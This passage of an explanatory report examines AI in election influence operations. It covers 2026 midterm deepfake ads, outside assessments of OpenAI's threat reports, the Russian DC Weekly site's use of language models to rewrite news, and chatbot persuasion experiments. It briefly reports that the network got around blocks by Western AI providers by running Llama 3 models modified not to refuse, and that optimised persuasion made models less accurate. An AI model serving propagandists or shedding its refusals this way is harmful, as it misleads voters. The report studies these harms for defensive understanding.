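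The study did not cover video or TikTok, where a deepfake could spread much more widely. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025), published that June, describes one that did. During the campaign, scammers had also bought social media ads leading to imitation news sites, where altered videos showed the prime minister, Mark Carney, promoting fake investments. Kapoor and Narayanan set scams aside as a separate problem, which is reasonable for a question about political persuasion. But in the middle of an election, voters still saw a party leader saying things he had never said.

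### The 2026 midterms

OpenAI announced new election measures in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections*. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes an invisible image watermark that can survive a screenshot, and a public tool for checking whether a picture came from OpenAI. The company also kept its ban on using its products for campaign messages at scale, including images and video.

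On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterms, OpenAI added that requests for images that showed election interference or might discourage voting would now produce cartoon-like illustrations instead of realistic ones. This addressed the gap the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found in March 2024. The measures do not restore the earlier refusal of all images of candidates.

By then campaigns were using AI far more than they had in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made at least partly with AI by May, with spending of about $20 million. It had found 164 by early September and 220 by 11 October, when spending had reached $137 million. For the 2024 campaigns it had found less than $50,000 in such spending, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. After the election,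 Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gave a final total of $187 million and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

These sums estimate what sponsors paid to run ads that used AI, whether or not the ads contained deepfakes. An ad can qualify because AI generated a handshake that would once have been stock footage. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the sums are an undercount because the group finds the ads through disclaimers, press reports and its own coders, and AI is often hard to spot. The group sorts the ads by sponsor and disclosure, so the totals do not show how many were made with OpenAI's tools.

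Some of the ads were deepfakes. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that he never gave. In New York, an ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, showed fake versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani disparaging themselves in a park. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reports that small text named Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor but did not mention AI, although state law requires AI disclosure. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint. More than 70% of the 220 ads found by October had no AI disclosure.

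Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution fits these ads fairly well, since the campaigns paid for their audience. But it does not explain why campaigns that could have bought the same airtime in 2024 hardly used AI. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that AI video had existed for a couple of years and that campaigns had held back because they were wary of the ethics and of how their own voters would react. His explanation is closer to what Daepp and colleagues heard in India. In 2026 many American campaigns evidently decided that the risk to their reputation was small, and New York's disclosure law did not deter Blakeman's campaign.

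The deepfake ads do not seem to have won many elections. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, beat Paxton, and Republicans lost heavily elsewhere. But a defeat is weak evidence about any single ad, because Paxton might have lost by more without it. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists still wanted to try plenty more.

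Advertising is the easiest AI content to count because it has a sponsor and a price. OECD's *AI-Generated Avatars Spread Pro-Trump Disinformation Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, describes realistic avatars of invented Trump supporters that flooded social media with partisan messages and falsehoods. A rule about images of real people would not have stopped them, because they were not deepfakes of anyone.

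## How outside researchers judged the reports

Researchers outside OpenAI began assessing its first threat report within days of its release on 30 May 2024. They generally welcomed it and accepted that the five operations it described had reached few people, but they were less willing to draw conclusions about operations that OpenAI had not caught. A university laboratory reported one of the best-documented cases of propagandists using an OpenAI model, an operation that spread much further than any in OpenAI's 2024 reports.

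### Praise, and a request for data

Josh Goldstein and Renée DiResta had worked with OpenAI researchers on the 2023 paper about language models and propaganda. In *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024), an op-ed for MIT Technology Review, they praised the company and argued that such reports should become normal in the industry. They approved of OpenAI putting its assessment of impact first, because exaggerated accounts of foreign trolls can themselves damage trust in elections. They also agreed that distribution was the main obstacle for propagandists. Posts that spread widely usually come from real influencers with an existing audience, whom well-funded states such as China secretly hire.

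The op-ed also mentioned a much larger operation that Meta had described the day before OpenAI's report came out. That network had 3.4 million followers across 98 pages and was apparently connected to a political party in Bangladesh. So covert operations could still attract big followings in 2024, even though the five that OpenAI described had not.

Goldstein and DiResta mainly asked OpenAI for data. Outsiders can learn only so much from a company's own description of an operation it has removed. Twitter regularly released the posts of state-linked accounts before Elon Musk bought it, and Meta shares material from removed networks with researchers. Goldstein and DiResta wanted OpenAI to move toward similar practices. OpenAI's October 2024 report provided some data, listing the four web domains of the Russian operation Stop News and reproducing sample posts from other operations. But it did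 not list the roughly 150 accounts behind its follower figures for A2Z, the network that praised Azerbaijan, so outsiders could not check those figures.

In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Goldstein also cautioned against reading too much into a single report, since nobody knew "what operations have yet to be discovered". Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, was glad that OpenAI was cracking down but found it "amusing" that the company publicly worried about election misuse while rapidly releasing the technology that made it possible. His complaint is about OpenAI's responsibility for the problem and doesn't show that its figures are wrong. It is still a reason to have someone else check them, because a company that wants to keep releasing models benefits from finding little harm.

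Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, thought the text campaigns were bound to disappoint. He told Dark Reading, in *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, that fewer and fewer people read articles, especially on sites they have never heard of. He was much more worried about synthetic images and video. If he is right, the failure of a text campaign is weak evidence of how a video campaign would do.

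Later assessments dealt more with whether companies publish such reports than with whether the findings hold up. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that compares AI companies, credits Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, with publishing misuse reports regularly. In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, the consultancy Forrester defends OpenAI and Anthropic against critics who expect their reports to match those of the top security firms, arguing that publishing them puts pressure on other AI companies to do the same. Anthropic was still publishing such reports in 2026, when its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* covered influence operations alongside hacking, surveillance and fraud. None of these publications verifies OpenAI's engagement figures.

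### The operations OpenAI did not find first

The main objection to the reports is that they can describe only the operations OpenAI caught. Its October 2024 report gives some idea of how serious this is, because it includes how each investigation began. Of the eight cases that did not involve hacking, four began with outside leads. These were the Iranian operation STORM-2035, the Rwandan election network, Stop News, which Meta had reported, and the hoax about a Russian troll, which OpenAI investigated after public reporting. All three hacking cases also began with tips.

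In these cases, outside leads pointed to accounts that were still active. If OpenAI had been catching nearly everything by itself, most of those leads would have pointed to accounts it had already banned. Its own searches were clearly missing some operations, but the report is a sample of cases and does not show that OpenAI missed half of them all. Nobody knows how many operations escaped both OpenAI and the outsiders.

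Outsiders were the first to notice both of the cases that spread furthest, the hoax and Stop News. OpenAI rated none of the four cases it found itself above Category 2 on the Breakout Scale. With eight cases this could be chance, but it could also be because OpenAI can find an operation from the operators' prompts before anyone has read the output, while outsiders usually have to come across the output first. A report based mainly on OpenAI's own searches would therefore tend to contain many operations with tiny audiences.

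Some misuse is also hard to recognise from prompts. OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that a meaningful share of it falls into a "gray zone". Someone who asks ChatGPT to translate an article or build a website may be a propagandist or an ordinary user. Operators also divide their work between companies. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that they may use different models at different stages, so one company may see only the translation or the code.

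OpenAI has evidence that others lack. Microsoft knew about STORM-2035's websites, but OpenAI could see that the same people were writing posts for X and Instagram. OpenAI shared this information, and Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network it had previously removed, which had targeted people in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two operations before. Meta's confirmation is an independent check on who was behind the account, but not on OpenAI's finding that the operation reached few people.

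### DC Weekly

The most useful outside study followed one propaganda site, DC Weekly, before and after it began using AI. The site looked like an American news outlet, but its journalists were fictional and it belonged to a Russian influence operation. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it in December 2023. Clemson researchers had already downloaded almost everything it had published. In a PNAS Nexus paper also called *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023.

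Until 20 September 2023 the site copied its stories word for word, mostly from the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Sometimes it replaced the original outlet's name with its own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere that day, now mainly by Fox News and Russian state media. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained notes about the instructions, such as a reminder to be cynical about NATO and the US government. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, apparently to help choose which to rewrite.

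The notice is the main evidence that the model was OpenAI's, but language models sometimes misidentify themselves. The start date is also slightly uncertain. The Washington Post, which reviewed documents obtained by a European intelligence service, reported that in about mid-2023 the man running the site was describing his use of AI to translate Russian articles. But Wack and colleagues could trace every story before 20 September to an original with the same wording, so the method clearly changed then.

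They compared the volume and range of articles in the two periods. For range, they used a statistical model that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated the entropy of these shares,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i*. Entropy is zero if an article has only one topic and rises as it spreads more evenly over several. A second model scored how strongly articles matched particular subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1.

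| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output, relative to the busier part of the earlier period | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average topic entropy | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The paper calls the increase in entropy "almost twice", but it is about 55%. The subject scores compare June with October 2023, and Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could explain the extra international news. The increases in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

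DC Weekly's rise in output reflects a different benefit from the saving in the 2023 cost formula, which compares a machine with a person writing by hand. The site had not been paying anyone to write. It had been copying articles, which already cost very little, but few outlets published stories with the slant it wanted. With a language model, it could add that slant to an ordinary Fox News report, so it had many more articles to choose from. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other changes inside the operation could have contributed to the increase.

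They also tested whether the AI-written articles were worse propaganda. They randomly chose ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from each period and showed them to a final sample of 880 Americans, recruited to match the population by age, gender and political affiliation. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site about equally credible in both periods.

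This is good evidence that the site could publish more without losing much persuasiveness. It does not prove that the two kinds of article were equally persuasive, because a survey of this size could miss a small difference. The site's sources had also changed, so the survey compared two ways of running the site rather than human and machine versions of the same story. And everyone in the survey was given an article to read, whereas most of the operations in OpenAI's reports failed to get their content in front of people.

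DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, and some reached a wide audience. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress, and several senior Republicans cited it as a reason to stop funding Ukraine, according to The Washington Post. That is enough for Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, while OpenAI rated nothing in its 2024 reports above Category 3.

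However, the study does not show that AI caused this success. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news mainly made the site look genuine to people who followed links to its invented stories. The first of these to go viral claimed that Zelensky's wife had spent $1.1 million at Cartier. It used a video of a supposed former shop employee who was really a student and beauty salon manager from St Petersburg. In May 2024 Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, found that the wider network was gaining traction with targeted material made by people, which it published alongside the AI text. AI helped to fill the site, but the operators could have filled it by copying, as they had until September.

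OpenAI does not appear to have reported the case at the time. Its May and October 2024 reports do not include DC Weekly among their operations, and no case title in its June report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) refers to the site or to CopyCop or Storm-1516, two names for the network behind it. OpenAI invents its own names for operations and publishes only some of its cases, so it may still have caught this one, and may even have banned the operators without saying so. The Washington Post reported that the network's sites began to have trouble using Western AI systems in spring 2024, but did not say which company was responsible.

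### Why so few people saw the posts

The two main explanations for the low reach of the influence operations in OpenAI's reports are that AI-written propaganda was never likely to find a large audience and that safeguards and bans stopped it from finding one. The case for keeping the safeguards depends heavily on which is right.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that the fear was misplaced. They note that AI misinformation has to compete for attention, and that voters already ignore most of the political material available to them. People who consume a lot of misinformation generally look for it and can already find plenty online, so adding more has little effect unless there is unmet demand. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they think improving the quality of misinformation also makes little difference.

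Simon and Altay also doubt that more exposure would change many votes. They cite a review of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another study, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout or views of the candidates. Simon and Altay accept that AI material could matter more where voters have little other information. Most of their evidence comes from rich democracies, so it is less useful for judging an operation like the one in Rwanda.

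There is some evidence that OpenAI's bans limited the operations. A2Z, for example, was silent through several European elections after its ban. But the ban cannot explain why A2Z's posts had attracted little attention before then. Social media companies may be more responsible for the low engagement, since they were removing accounts and limiting their reach throughout. Outsiders cannot measure that effect without data from the platforms.

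The network behind DC Weekly lost access to Western models and carried on, which makes it close to a test of how much losing access matters. The Washington Post identified its operator as John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, and reported that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid him. Dougan denied running the sites or having any connection to the Russian government. The newspaper reported that he obtained a server with its own AI generator after the trouble with Western models in spring 2024. The U.S. Treasury, announcing sanctions that December, said that a Moscow centre working with the GRU had built such a server to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block it.

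NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, put the network's views at 37.7 million in May 2024 and 64 million in October, which its researcher presented as a substantial increase. But the October figure is a running total since September 2023. If the May figure is too, the network's average rose from about 4.7 million views a month to about 5.3 million. Its audience did not noticeably shrink when it lost access to Western AI or grow much when it had its own.

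The move did cause problems. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found signs that the network was using small versions of Meta's openly available Llama 3, modified not to refuse requests. These models sometimes failed to follow instructions, and the sites published their confused replies as news. Dougan complained in January 2025 that there were no very good models for promoting Russian news. Yet the network set up more than 300 websites that year, and its stories routinely reached Categories 3 and 4.

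This fits the first explanation better, at least for a state-backed operator that can pay for its own equipment. The network kept its audience because it invented scandals and had sympathetic influencers to spread them, and it could still do this after changing its language model. A ban may still be a serious obstacle for a small commercial operator. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar operations that OpenAI banned at different times, using the kind of data Goldstein and DiResta asked for.

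### Persuasion in private conversations

All of this evidence concerns material published for a wide audience, whereas Sam Altman had worried most about one-to-one persuasion. Simon and Altay think concerns about persuasion through people's relationships with AI systems are also overblown. Experiments published later in 2025 fit that view less well.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that argued for a candidate in a real election. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, though some of their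 claims were false.

A larger study suggests that operators could do this without detailed personal data. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added much less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

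These effects are larger than the effects researchers usually find for political advertising, but the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot for a study. A covert operator would first have to get voters to start a conversation and stay in it.
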